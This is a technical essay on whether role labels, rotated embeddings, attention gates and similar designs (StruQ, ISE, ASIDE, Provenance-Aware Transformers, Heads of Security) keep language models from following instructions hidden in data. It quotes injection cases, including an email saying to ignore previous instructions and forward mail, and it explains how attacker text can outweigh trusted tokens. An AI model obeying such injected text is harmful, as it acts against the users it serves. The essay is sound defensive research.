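# Do role embeddings and separate input channels guarantee that a language model keeps instructions and data apart?

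## Instructions, data and what a guarantee of separation would say

Instruction–data separation means that a language model follows the instruction part of its input and only processes the data part. Processing a text means summarising it, translating it or looking something up in it, without following any instructions it contains. Every application that gives a language model text from outsiders depends on this separation to some degree.

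Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, illustrate a lack of separation with a simulated email client built on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium model. The instructions allowed the model to summarise emails and to send emails at the user's request, told it never to act on requests inside emails, and asked it to summarise the messages that followed. In one message, Daniel, who was planning a team-building event, asked for a reply with the subject "Confirm". The model's output contained a call to the email-sending function, addressed to Daniel, with that subject. Daniel had made an ordinary request to a human reader, with no attack involved, and the model acted on a sentence that it should only have summarised.

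When the sender is hostile, the same failure becomes prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails on a project and send the summary to a manager. One email in the mailbox contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the user's top email to an outside address. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool output, so the attacker needs no access to the system. For example, a job applicant could hide text in a CV, as described in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

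In all these cases, the application can identify the data by its source. It fetched the email itself, for example, so it can pass the email to the model with a role label, a tag that marks each token as trusted instruction or untrusted data. How much the label helps depends on how the model processes its input.

### How a transformer reads its input

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, a matrix with one row of learned numbers for every vocabulary entry, and uses that row as the starting state at the token's position. This state is a vector that at first represents only the token itself. The model's layers update it in sequence, gradually adding information about earlier tokens.

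The taking-in happens through attention. From the state at each position *i* the model computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. Position *i* scores every position *j* up to and including itself by the product of its own query with *j*'s key, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

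updateᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights at each position add up to one. If three visible tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by √d, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The restriction to *j* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which keeps the model from attending to future tokens (*Making Transformers Logical*, 2026).

The remaining operations in a layer are normalisation, which rescales a state, and a small neural network called the MLP. Both work on each position alone. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) records this as a lemma, and Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, draws the consequence that in a pure transformer only attention moves information from one position to another. (Hybrid models with recurrent layers have a further route, because a recurrent state runs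 through all positions.)

To produce the next token, the model converts the final state at the last position into a probability for every vocabulary entry, samples one, appends it to the input and repeats the process. Daniel's email can therefore affect the answer only through attention, which carries information from the email to the position that produces the answer, either directly or through positions in between.

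The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as a single continuous stream of tokens. Role tags divide the stream, but in an ordinary model a tag is another token with its own row in the table, and it affects the words after it only through attention. The starting state at a position depends only on the token and its place in the sequence, a fact that *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) uses as the first step of a proof. So the word "send" starts from the same row of the table in both the user's request and Daniel's email.

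An ordinary model must therefore learn during training to infer from context whether a token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on this observation. The earlier paper by Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. It treats a model as a function g(s, d) that maps an instruction argument *s* and a data argument *d* to a probability distribution over outputs. If g simply joins its two arguments, a sentence at the end of *s* and the same sentence at the start of *d* produce the same string, and no amount of training could make the model treat them differently. (The paper's benchmark measure, SEP, rests on a comparison of this kind.) Tags between the arguments make the two strings different, but the learned weights still determine how the model responds to that difference.

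### The comparison with databases

Programmers met a similar confusion decades ago in databases. A website that looks up customers by name might build its query by pasting the visitor's input into a command in SQL, the standard database language. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs the rest as a command.

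Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go. The database parses the command, which fixes which parts are code, before it receives the name. The name then fills the placeholder as a value. If the name contains SQL, the database searches for a customer whose name is that text. David C says this guarantees that the engine can never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues point to a parallel in hardware, where processors let the operating system mark regions of memory as non-executable.

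Both protections combine a separate channel or mark for the data with a mechanism that never executes anything from that channel. A role label supplies only the mark. A language model has no parser, and the structure of its task is never fixed before the data comes in. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". I think the comparison also fails more fundamentally for any summariser, because a model has to interpret Daniel's request to report it, whereas a database can store or match a name without understanding it.

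David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection was, and he advises developers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and to limit the damage. His premise is that the technology draws no inherent distinction between data and instructions, which is true of ordinary models but not quite true of models whose data tokens start from different vectors than their instruction tokens. Those models receive the distinction, at least at the input. Whether that is enough to keep instructions and data apart as a parser does is an open question.

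### Noninterference, and which outputs to protect

Computer security has an exact notion for guarantees of this kind, called noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits it to Goguen and Meseguer. A party *u* is noninterfering with a party *v* if no action of *u* can influence the outputs that *v* later sees. Much of the literature applies the idea to secrecy, where it means that changing the secret input does not change the public output, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. Prompt injection violates the reverse requirement, integrity, which they describe as preventing information from flowing in from inappropriate sources.

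Write *s* for the instructions, *d* and *d′* for any two pieces of data, *Y* for the model's output and *f(Y)* for the part of the output under protection. Because language models sample their outputs, the condition has to compare probabilities, a point that Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, make about agents. Noninterference from data to the protected output then says that, for all *s*, *d*, *d′* and every possible value *y*,

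Pr[f(Y) = y | s, d] = Pr[f(Y) = y | s, d′]

Under this guarantee, replacing the email with any other email while keeping the instructions fixed leaves the distribution of the protected part of the output exactly the same.

The word "any" makes noninterference a claim about all pairs of runs that differ only in the input in question. In his lectures on information flow, Chong traces the underlying test to a 1976 definition by Cohen, under which an output depends on an input if two runs that differ only in that input give different outputs. In a deterministic system, one such pair refutes noninterference, but even a thousand pairs with matching outputs do not establish it. Attack tests can therefore show that a model lacks the property, but showing that a model has it requires an argument about the computation.

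If *f(Y)* is the whole output, the guarantee makes the data useless, because the assistant would have to write the same summary for every email. Costa and colleagues call full noninterference too restrictive for agents, though they are discussing secrecy there. A useful guarantee has to name the outputs it protects and let the others vary. For the email assistant, the natural choice is the list of function calls and their recipients. Daniel may then change the wording of the summary, but not whether the assistant sends a message or to whom. Costa and colleagues propose a policy of this type, which allows a consequential tool call only if the call and its arguments carry trusted labels.

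Such a guarantee limits some tasks more than others. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data is. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data independent if the program can pass the emails by reference, without showing them to the model that plans the calls. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" is not, because the list determines which tools the assistant needs. For a task like that, enforcing noninterference over tool calls blocks the task as well as the attack.

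Security engineers usually respond with controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, in which a system treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Rushby's report covers policies under which one part of a system may influence another only through a named intermediary, such as an encryption device. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) adapt the definition to agents. They specify what a document may legitimately convey, name a forbidden event, and require that the probability of that event differ by at most a small amount ε between a hostile document and a harmless one with the same permitted content. The bound must hold against every efficient attacker, so a low success rate on a list of known attacks does not establish it.

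Even a strict guarantee over function calls does not stop instructions in the data from changing the text the model writes. If Daniel adds "describe this event as compulsory" and the summary does so, the function calls are unchanged and the guarantee holds, but the user has a misleading summary.

### Unforgeable, readable and binding labels

Three claims about a role label are easily confused: that an attacker cannot forge it, that the model's internal states encode it, and that it controls what the model does.

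A label is unforgeable if no text the attacker writes can change it. Plain text tags can be forged. If the application puts an email between an opening and a closing tag, the sender can type the closing tag and continue as though the developer were writing. The application can prevent this by assigning roles according to source, so that everything from an external file counts as data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues assume this for ASIDE, and note that delimiters inside the file then cannot change its role. An engineer can check this property by reading the application's code, without running the model.

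A role label is readable at a given layer if a classifier can recover a token's role from the model's state at that token's position. Readability is a matter of degree, and a label that is easy to recover at the first layer may be harder to recover at a later one. The model's behaviour alone does not show whether a label is readable. Ye and colleagues observe that when changing a role leaves the output unchanged, the model may have represented the role wrongly, or represented it correctly and ignored the hierarchy.

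A label is binding if the computation itself fixes its effect on behaviour, whatever values the weights take. One test is to let an adversary choose every weight while the architecture stays the same. If the noninterference formula still holds for the protected output, the label is binding. *Post-Boundary Bridge* states that, in attention structures, parameter values may suppress a dependency that the structure allows but cannot create one that it excludes. Training a model to disregard commands in emails is suppression in this sense. Alpay and Alpay similarly distinguish annotating a boundary, which may change how likely a violation is, from enforcing it, which makes the forbidden content or action impossible.

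In practice, a system can have some of the three properties without the others. A binding rule gives little protection if the attacker can relabel his own text. The rule can work without a readable label, because cutting a connection between two positions has its effect whether or not any state records why. A label can also be unforgeable and readable without being binding. The model's states may correctly mark Daniel's sentence as data at every layer, and the model may still send him his confirmation.

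## How the designs mark trusted and untrusted tokens

An application can pass role labels to a model at several depths. It can put markers between instructions and data in the token sequence, change each data token's initial vector, add a role signal at later layers, or change how strongly the model attends to data tokens. The designs below follow roughly that order. Each combines a rule fixed by an engineer with numbers learned in training.

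### Reserved delimiters: StruQ

A sender who forges an application's text tags can also insert a fake answer to the developer's request before his own instruction. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) call this a completion attack in *StruQ* and build their defence around it. Their system takes the prompt and the data as two separate inputs, together called a structured query. An ordinary program, the front end, combines them into one sequence, which a specially trained model reads.

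StruQ's front end starts from the format of Alpaca, an early open instruction-following model. Each part of an Alpaca prompt begins with a header made of three hash marks, the word "instruction", "input" or "response", and a colon. StruQ replaces these pieces with five reserved tokens: one for the hash marks, one for each of the three words and one for the colon. The front end then deletes from the data any string that would become a reserved token.

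The filter deletes delimiters repeatedly until the text stops changing. If it made only one pass, a sender could split a delimiter in two and put a second copy in the gap, so that deleting the inner copy would join the outer halves into a new delimiter. The filter also deletes every pair of ordinary hash marks, because Chen and colleagues found that these could sometimes pass for the reserved token. A minor drawback is that an email loses the marks on its Markdown subheadings.

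The reserved tokens are new to the vocabulary, so each needs a row in the embedding table. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning alone could not teach the model a new token from scratch, so they copy the row of the corresponding ordinary token. The reserved token for "instruction", for example, starts with the same vector as the word. Training then moves the copies away from the originals. The shared starting point may be why plain hash marks still had some effect.

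The other half of the system is the training set. Each original example consists of a prompt *p*, some data *d* and a reference answer *r*. Chen and colleagues leave half of the examples as they are. To the data of a quarter they append a prompt *p′* and data *d′* from another example, which gives

(p, d + p′ + d′) → r

where the plus sign joins two texts. The reference answer is still *r*, so the model gains nothing by answering *p′*. The remaining quarter imitates completion attacks:

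(p, d + fake header + fake answer + fake header + p′ + d′) → r

The fake answer has to differ from *r*, or the model would learn to copy its input. The fake headers come from a large collection, which gives the model practice in ignoring lookalikes that the filter misses. Examples without any data stay unchanged. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the base models Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on this mixture.

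The template and the filter are fixed, and an engineer can check them by reading a few lines of code. But the model learns what the reserved tokens mean entirely from training. These tokens also appear only at the boundaries, so the words of Daniel's email between them are unmarked.

### A vector for each role: ISE

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that boundary marks are weak in long inputs. Only a few tokens carry the role information, so its influence is likely to fade when the data is, say, a whole novel. They also warn that attackers may extract the delimiters and exploit them. StruQ filters out exact copies of the delimiters, but this doesn't stop the role information from fading. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) addresses the fading by marking every token.

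The model receives a second lookup table beside its embedding table. The new table has one row per role, by default four: system, user, data and output. The application supplies a role number *hₘ* for each token *tₘ*, and the model adds the two rows:

xₘ = E_token[tₘ] + E_role[hₘ]

Suppose each embedding has only two entries. The row for "send" is (2, 1), the data row is (0.5, −1) and the user row is (0, 0.5). Adding the rows gives "send" a starting vector of (2.5, 0) in Daniel's email and (2, 1.5) in the user's request. Every other word in the email also shifts by (0.5, −1), so the distances between the email's words don't change.

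With four roles and Llama-3-8B's 4,096-entry embeddings, the table holds only 16,384 numbers. Wu and colleagues took the idea from BERT, an earlier language model that used segment embeddings to tell two sentences apart. They added a row for the model's own output, partly so that each generated token also has a role, and partly because a model's reply may contain a request, such as asking the user for more details. Developers can add rows for finer distinctions, such as between tool output and web pages.

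Only the lookup and the addition are fixed in ISE. Fine-tuning sets the four role vectors along with all the model's other weights. If it left the vectors equal, every token would shift by the same amount and the roles would again be indistinguishable at the input. Even four very different vectors would not determine which role the model obeys. The model has to learn that from the training examples, and ordinary conversation data lacks suitable labels. For one of their training sets, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o split 10,000 prompts into system instructions, user instructions and data.

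Some ISE models were trained only on clean examples, and others were also trained on examples with malicious instructions. ISE therefore does not depend on StruQ's training mixture, though a developer can combine the two.

### Rotated embeddings: ASIDE

Zverev and colleagues wanted data tokens to differ from instruction tokens at the input by an amount that training could not shrink. A direct solution would be to learn a second embedding table for data, but this would double the number of input embedding parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 128,256 vocabulary entries of 4,096 numbers each, the second table would add about 525 million parameters. Training it would also require a lot of text with every token labeled as instruction or data, and web text doesn't have those labels.

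ASIDE computes the second embedding from the first. It divides the entries of a data token's embedding into consecutive pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

If the row for "send" is (2, 1), the word's initial vector is (2, 1) in an instruction and (−1, 2) in an email. Both vectors have length √5, and they are perpendicular because their dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. In a full embedding with thousands of entries, each pair (x₁, x₂) adds x₁ × (−x₂) + x₂ × x₁ = 0 to the dot product, so the full embedding is also perpendicular to its rotated copy.

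The rotation preserves the lengths of the data tokens' embeddings and the angles between them. If "send" and "forward" have similar embeddings as instructions, their rotated versions are just as similar. Pretraining already built these relations into the embedding table, and ASIDE reuses them.

A token's rotated vector is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to that same token's original vector. The rotated "send" could still lie close to the unrotated vector of an unrelated word, because the rotation maps the whole embedding space onto itself and does not reserve a region for data. An exact match is very unlikely in a table with finitely many rows and thousands of dimensions, so the starting vector normally reveals the role.

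ASIDE adds no parameters because its rotation is fixed. During the embedding lookup, the program rotates each data token's embedding by swapping the two entries in each pair and changing the sign of one. It identifies data tokens using a list that has a one for each data token and a zero for every other token.

The model still needs fine-tuning, because pretraining fitted its first layer to unrotated embeddings. For example, a component of that layer that reads only the first number in each pair would get 2 for "send" in an instruction and −1 in an email, and pretraining did not fit the weights to the second case. Fine-tuning has to restore the model's ability to recognise rotated words and also teach it not to obey them, since a 90-degree rotation has no such meaning by itself.

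Zverev and colleagues trained the ASIDE models on about 51,800 ordinary instruction-following examples, each with a task, an input and a reference answer. Unlike StruQ's training data, these examples contained no injected instructions. Tasks always appeared in unrotated form and the accompanying text in rotated form. The training updated all the weights. The models also had clues to the roles besides rotation, because special tokens separated the two parts and the system prompt explained which was which.

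Zverev and colleagues tried eight rotation angles on the model Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees gave the best separation. Their published design distinguishes only two roles. Adding more levels would require further rotations or similar transformations, which they leave to future work, whereas ISE needs only another row in its embedding table for each new level.

### Learned shifts: DRIP and CAHL

In *DRIP*, Liu, Lin and Dong (2025) let training choose the transformation. Where *e* is the embedding of a data token, the model uses

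e′ = e + eW + b

with a learned matrix *W* and a learned vector *b*. If *W* is zero, every data token moves by the same offset, as in ISE. If *b* is zero and *W* has suitable values, the formula gives ASIDE's rotation. DRIP can therefore represent either of the other designs for two roles, but nothing holds it to them.

DRIP also adds a path at the output. Just before the model scores the possible next tokens, it combines the usual final state with the final state of the last instruction token. The simpler version averages them:

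h′ = ½ h_output + ½ h_instruction

When the instruction comes before the data, the causal mask prevents the data from affecting *h_instruction*. That half of the average therefore adds a fixed amount to each candidate token's score, whatever the email contains, but the email can still affect the scores through the other half.

Liu and colleagues also object to training a model to ignore instructions in data. A model asked to translate a paragraph that contains "Tell me the capital of France" should translate that sentence too. StruQ's reference answers were written for data without the added instruction, so in such a case training on them teaches the model to leave the sentence out. DRIP uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In the preferred answers, the model processes all the data, including the injected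 sentence. In the rejected answers, it carries out the injected task. Liu and colleagues draw legitimate and injected tasks from the same source, so the same instruction can occur in both roles and the model cannot rely on wording to tell them apart.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, criticise ISE for giving every token in a role the same offset. Their design, CAHL, keeps the role vector and adds a second vector that depends on the text. One attention step summarises each segment, using a mask that limits attention to tokens in the same segment. A second combines information across segments. The model then scales the result by a learned factor and adds it to the embedding. These additions increase the size of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.67 per cent.

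CAHL's published formulas give all tokens in a segment the same query for the summary. If those tokens could all attend to the whole segment, their summaries would be identical, so any variation must come from a causal restriction or position information. The sender still cannot change the role number, but the cross-segment step means that the vector accompanying it can depend on what the sender writes.

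### Labels inside the layers

In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) hypothesise that delimiters and role embeddings are limited because their signal enters only at the input and has to persist through every later layer. They supply the role again inside the network by augmenting the tokens' intermediate states with trainable vectors. Each layer that receives the signal has its own vectors, so the signal can suit the states at that depth.

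Provenance-Aware Transformers act on attention as well as on the embeddings. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, borrow from operating-system security the idea that the source of an operation should determine what it may do. The application assigns each token to one of four rings. Ring 0 holds the operator's system prompt, ring 1 the model's own earlier output, ring 2 the user's input and other permitted content, and ring 3 untrusted external content. As in ISE, each ring has a learned vector, but here a learned scale α multiplies it:

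xᵢ = E_token[tᵢ] + α E_ring[rᵢ]

The scale α starts at 0.1. The design includes it because the model normalises the sum immediately afterwards, which preserves the relative lengths of the token embedding and the ring's contribution. If the contribution is a tenth as long as the token embedding and fine-tuning doubles the token embedding's length, the contribution falls to a twentieth of that length. Training could lengthen the ring vectors instead, so α does not let the model represent anything new, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a single scale is easier to optimise.

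They call the attention bias the core of the defence. The model adds a number to each attention score according to the ring of the token that reads and the ring of the token that it reads from:

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

All layers and heads share the same four-by-four matrix *B*. (A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer.) Before the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set two entries to a large negative value, −δ, and the rest to zero. One entry reduces how much the model's output tokens attend to external content. The other does the same for user tokens, because information from external content could otherwise reach the output through them. The system prompt needs no such entry because it comes first, and the causal mask already prevents its tokens from attending to later text.

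In the earlier attention example, three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Suppose the token with the score of 2 belongs to Daniel's email, the others are trusted and δ is 5. Subtracting δ lowers the email token's score to −3, and the weights become about 1, 72 and 27 per cent. If the email token's original score had been 7, the subtraction would have left it at 2, with a weight of about 67 per cent.

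Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "physical-level separation" and an architectural guarantee. The formula provides less than that, because the penalty is finite and training can change its initial value. Their stated aim is also to stop untrusted tokens from acting as instructions while still letting them influence the answer in other ways. The bias cannot make that distinction. A number in *B* reduces everything that a head reads from the email, including the date of the team-building event as well as the request for a reply, so the remaining weights have to learn the difference.

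The training has two stages. In the first, about 105,000 examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code accustom the pretrained model to the ring labels. Two extra loss terms act on the ring vectors *e₀* for the system prompt and *e₂* for the user:

L_orth = cos²(e₀, e₂)

L_auth = max(0, ‖e₂‖ − ‖e₀‖ + m)

L_orth pushes the system and user vectors towards a right angle, and L_auth penalises the model unless the system vector is longer than the user vector by at least a margin *m*. Neither term involves ring 3, which holds the attacker's text. The model learns to resist that text in the second stage, from 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contain an injected instruction.

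### A gate for each attention head: Heads of Security

A single bias for all heads reduces useful and dangerous reading alike. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on evidence that different heads do different work, such as copying text or following instructions. It gives each head its own attention gates, so training can restrict a head that helps to follow instructions while a head that copies a date can still read the email.

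The application assigns every token to one of three channels. The trusted channel normally covers the system prompt, the user's prompt and the model's own output. The untrusted channel covers tool output, and a template channel covers the special tokens that structure a chat. Each head has a table *g* with nine learned numbers, one for each combination of reading channel and source channel. Where *cᵢ* is the channel of token *i*, the head computes its attention weights as

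aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + log σ(g[cᵢ, cⱼ]) )

Softmax stands for the exponentiation and division in the earlier attention formula. The function σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns any number g into a value between 0 and 1. Because the exponential of log σ(g) is σ(g), the gate multiplies a token's contribution by σ(g) before the division.

In the three-token example, if the gate for the email token is 0.1 and the gates for the trusted tokens are 1, the weights change from 67, 24 and 9 per cent to about 17, 61 and 22 per cent. If all three gates were 0.1, the weights would not change, because the common factor cancels and only the ratios between gates matter. A head can therefore also learn to give untrusted text relatively more weight by lowering its gate for trusted text, and a minority of heads in the trained models do so.

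The causal mask is added to the score in the same way, but its value is minus infinity, so the weight is exactly zero. A sigmoid of a finite number never reaches zero, so Shilov and colleagues' gates can only make attention across the instruction–data boundary small, unlike the hard masks of other designs. They nevertheless describe the separation as a hard trust boundary.

What most distinguishes this design from the others is how little it trains. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and nine numbers per head give

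80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080

trained numbers in a model of 70 billion. All the original weights stay frozen. If every token in an input belonged to one channel, the model would compute exactly what it computed before. Real chats always include template tokens, so in practice some gates still apply, but the training cannot rewrite the model's other abilities.

Shilov and colleagues train the gates with DPO on pairs of answers to inputs that contain an injected instruction. The preferred answer follows the user and the rejected one follows the injection, so the gates learn which attention patterns lead to the preferred answer on these examples. The method needs ordinary attention because the gates multiply the separate weight for each pair of tokens. Models with linear attention don't have these weights and would need a different mechanism.

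### What the application has to get right

All of these designs assume that the application knows where each piece of text came from, labels it correctly and does not let an attacker write in a trusted part of the input. Zhang and colleagues state in their threat model that the attacker may control a web page or an email, but not the policy that assigns the rings. Zverev and colleagues do not cover general chatbots, which would have to infer the roles.

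The assumption is reasonable for an email client, but less clearly so in other cases. If a user copies Daniel's email into the chat window, a program that labels text by input field will treat Daniel's words as the user's own. Heads of Security allows untrusted passages inside a user's prompt, but the application has to find them. A web page can also mix sources. In one test, Shilov and colleagues treated text written by the site's users as untrusted and interface elements that those users could not change as trusted. Making this distinction requires knowing how the site works.

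Heads of Security normally puts the model's own output in the trusted channel, and Provenance-Aware Transformers gives it ring 1. These labels record which party produced the tokens, not where their content came from. If the assistant copies Daniel's request into its notes, the copy is therefore labeled as the assistant's text, and the restrictions on the original don't apply to it.

The training data for Provenance-Aware Transformers labels attacks more precisely than a deployed application could. To build an attack example, Zhang and colleagues insert an adversarial instruction into a passage, assign that instruction to ring 3 and leave the surrounding passage in ring 2. They build the held-out test examples the same way. But an email reaches an application with no label showing which sentence is the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple policy of putting all external content in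 ring 3, which would apply the bias to the whole email, including the parts that the user wants summarised.

Even a correct source label does not always determine whether a model should follow an instruction. As Shilov and colleagues point out, a user who asks an agent to install a software package may want it to follow the instructions that come with the package. Those instructions come from an external source, but the user has authorised some of them, and a role label cannot show which ones.

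The table assumes that the application assigns the labels correctly.

| Design | Where the label enters | Can text forge it? | What training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Reserved tokens between prompt and data | No exact copies; lookalikes can pass the filter | Delimiter embeddings and all model weights |
| ISE | A role vector added to each token embedding | No | Role vectors and all model weights |
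| ASIDE | A 90-degree rotation of each data embedding | No | All model weights; the rotation is fixed |
| DRIP | A shift of each data embedding, plus an instruction state at the output | No | The shift and, in one version, the way the two final states combine |
| CAHL | A role vector and a context-dependent vector added to each embedding | Not the role number; the context-dependent vector can vary with the text | Both vectors, their scale and all model weights |
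| Augmented intermediate representations | Token states inside the network | No | Separate role vectors for different layers |
| Provenance-Aware Transformers | Token embeddings and attention scores in every layer | No | Ring vectors, their scale, 16 shared bias values and the model weights |
| Heads of Security | Attention scores in every head | No | Gate values only, nine per head in Llama-3.3-70B |

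## Why a role label does not bind a transformer that mixes its tokens

Even if an application labels every token of Daniel's email correctly, and Daniel cannot change the labels, the model still has to read the email to summarise it. A transformer reads through attention, which adds information from the email to information from the instructions, so none of the role labels described so far is binding.

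### One sum for trusted and untrusted text

Let *n* be the position that produces the next token, *T* the trusted positions it can attend to and *U* the untrusted ones. The attention update then has two parts:

updateₙ = Σ(j in T) aₙⱼ vⱼ + Σ(j in U) aₙⱼ vⱼ

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) bases an impossibility argument on this split. The model adds the whole update to the state at *n*, and the later layers compute the next token's probabilities from that state.

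Suppose the state has only two numbers, and the model calls the email-sending function if the second is larger than the first and writes a summary otherwise. The instructions contribute (2, 0). If an ordinary email contributes (1, 1), the sum is (3, 1) and the model writes the summary. If a hostile email contributes (0, 4), the sum is (2, 4) and the model calls the function. The later layers receive only the sum, and the sum for the ordinary email would also be (3, 1) if the instructions had contributed (1, 1) and the email (2, 0).

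A model could avoid the problem by keeping email content in a third number that has no effect on function calls. A real model's state has thousands of numbers, and training may well produce such an arrangement. But the separation would depend on the learned weights in every layer, since each layer reads the state and adds to it.

The email also affects the trusted part of the sum, because the attention weights add up to one. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the first token belongs to the email. The two trusted tokens then share about 33 per cent of the weight. If the sender finds a word that scores 4 instead of 2, the trusted tokens' share falls to about 6 per cent. An email can therefore weaken the instructions even if its value vectors are all zero.

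From the second layer on, the trusted part may contain information from the email. The causal mask keeps the email from affecting instructions that come before it, but any trusted token after the email can have taken in some of its content. The sets *T* and *U* therefore record where each token came from, but not where all the information in its state came from.

Ordinary attention gives every visible token some weight, because exponentials are always positive. The email therefore always has a term in the sum, which Pant and colleagues call control-path exposure. The email can influence the model's choice of action through this term, but the weights determine whether a particular email changes that choice.

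### What a role vector does to attention scores

With instructional segment embedding, the input at position *i* is *eᵢ + rᵢ*, the token's embedding plus its role vector. Let *M* combine the query matrix, the key matrix and the division by √d. Leaving aside normalisation and position information, the first layer's attention score is

scoreᵢⱼ = (eᵢ + rᵢ)ᵀ M (eⱼ + rⱼ)

= eᵢᵀMeⱼ + eᵢᵀMrⱼ + rᵢᵀMeⱼ + rᵢᵀMrⱼ

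The first term compares content with content, the two middle terms compare content with role, and the last compares role with role. Only the terms containing *rⱼ* depend on the label of the token that the model is reading. If the same word appears once in the email and once in the user's request, its two scores differ by

(eᵢ + rᵢ)ᵀ M (r_data − r_user)

The word's own embedding, *eⱼ*, no longer appears, so for a given reading token, the data label changes the score of every word in the email by the same amount, whether the word belongs to a date or a command.

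Let *M* be the identity matrix, so that scores are plain dot products, and let the reading token's embedding and role vector add up to (1.5, 1.5). In the earlier ISE example, "send" started as (2.5, 0) in Daniel's email and as (2, 1.5) in the user's request. It scores 3.75 in the email, where it has the data label, which is 1.5 points lower than the 5.25 it scores in the request. But the email's writer can choose a different word. One with the embedding (3, 2) starts as (3.5, 1) in the email and scores 6.75, more than the user's "send".

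ISE does not guarantee that the content terms stay smaller than the role terms. Once training has fixed the weights, the content terms have a maximum because the vocabulary is finite, but neither the design nor the training objective requires the penalty for data to exceed that maximum.

The role vector also passes into the value that attention collects. Write *A* for the total attention weight on the email and *W* for the value matrix. The email's part of the update is then

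Σ(j in U) aₙⱼ W eⱼ + A · W r_data

The email's content arrives in full, together with a signal of how much of the attention went to data. Later layers can use this signal and combine role and content in ways that the first layer's scores cannot, for example by weakening commands in data while leaving dates unchanged, but they have to learn to do so. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

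### Why later layers can disregard a rotation

Training cannot change ASIDE's 90-degree rotation, but the rotation is reversible. If *R* turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁), its inverse *R⁻¹* turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, −x₁). The inverse turns the rotated "send", (−1, 2), back into the original (2, 1).

The rotation therefore loses no information about the email. Anything that a later layer could compute from an original embedding *x* it could in principle also compute from *Rx*, since

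f(x) = f(R⁻¹(Rx))

for every function *f*. For noninterference, by contrast, some of the information in the email would have to be unable to reach the protected output.

The rotation does guarantee that the first layer receives the role. If a matrix *W* gave each vector the same result as its rotated copy, then *W*(*I* − *R*) would be zero, where *I* is the identity matrix and *R* is the rotation. Since *I* − *R* has an inverse, *W* itself would have to be zero, which would erase the words too. Any nonzero linear projection in the first layer therefore gives different results for at least some possible vectors and their rotated copies.

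The small neural network in each layer is not linear, however, so it can discard the role. For example, it could square the two numbers in each pair and add the results. For "send" this gives 2² + 1² = 5 in an instruction and (−1)² + 2² = 5 in an email. If later layers recognised words only by these sums, they would treat a word the same way in both roles.

Changing the weights can even reverse the roles while the architecture and labels stay the same. Someone could take an ASIDE model that follows unrotated text and ignores rotated text, and replace every row *x* of its embedding table with *R⁻¹x*, leaving the other weights alone. (This assumes the model doesn't also use the table to score its output tokens.) The row for "send" becomes (1, −2). In an email, ASIDE's fixed rotation turns this into (2, 1), the vector that the later layers used to receive for "send" in an instruction. Apart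 from clues such as special tokens, those layers now receive emails in the form that they learned to follow.

Zverev and colleagues considered whether a model might learn the inverse rotation in its early layers and so cancel the benefit of ASIDE. They ran an ASIDE model and an ordinary fine-tuned model on the same prompts and compared the directions of their states at the last input position. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) began near 0, rose to 0.8 at layer 8 and fell to about 0.7 by the last layer. An ISE model came closer to the ordinary model, with a similarity above 0.9 at layer 9.

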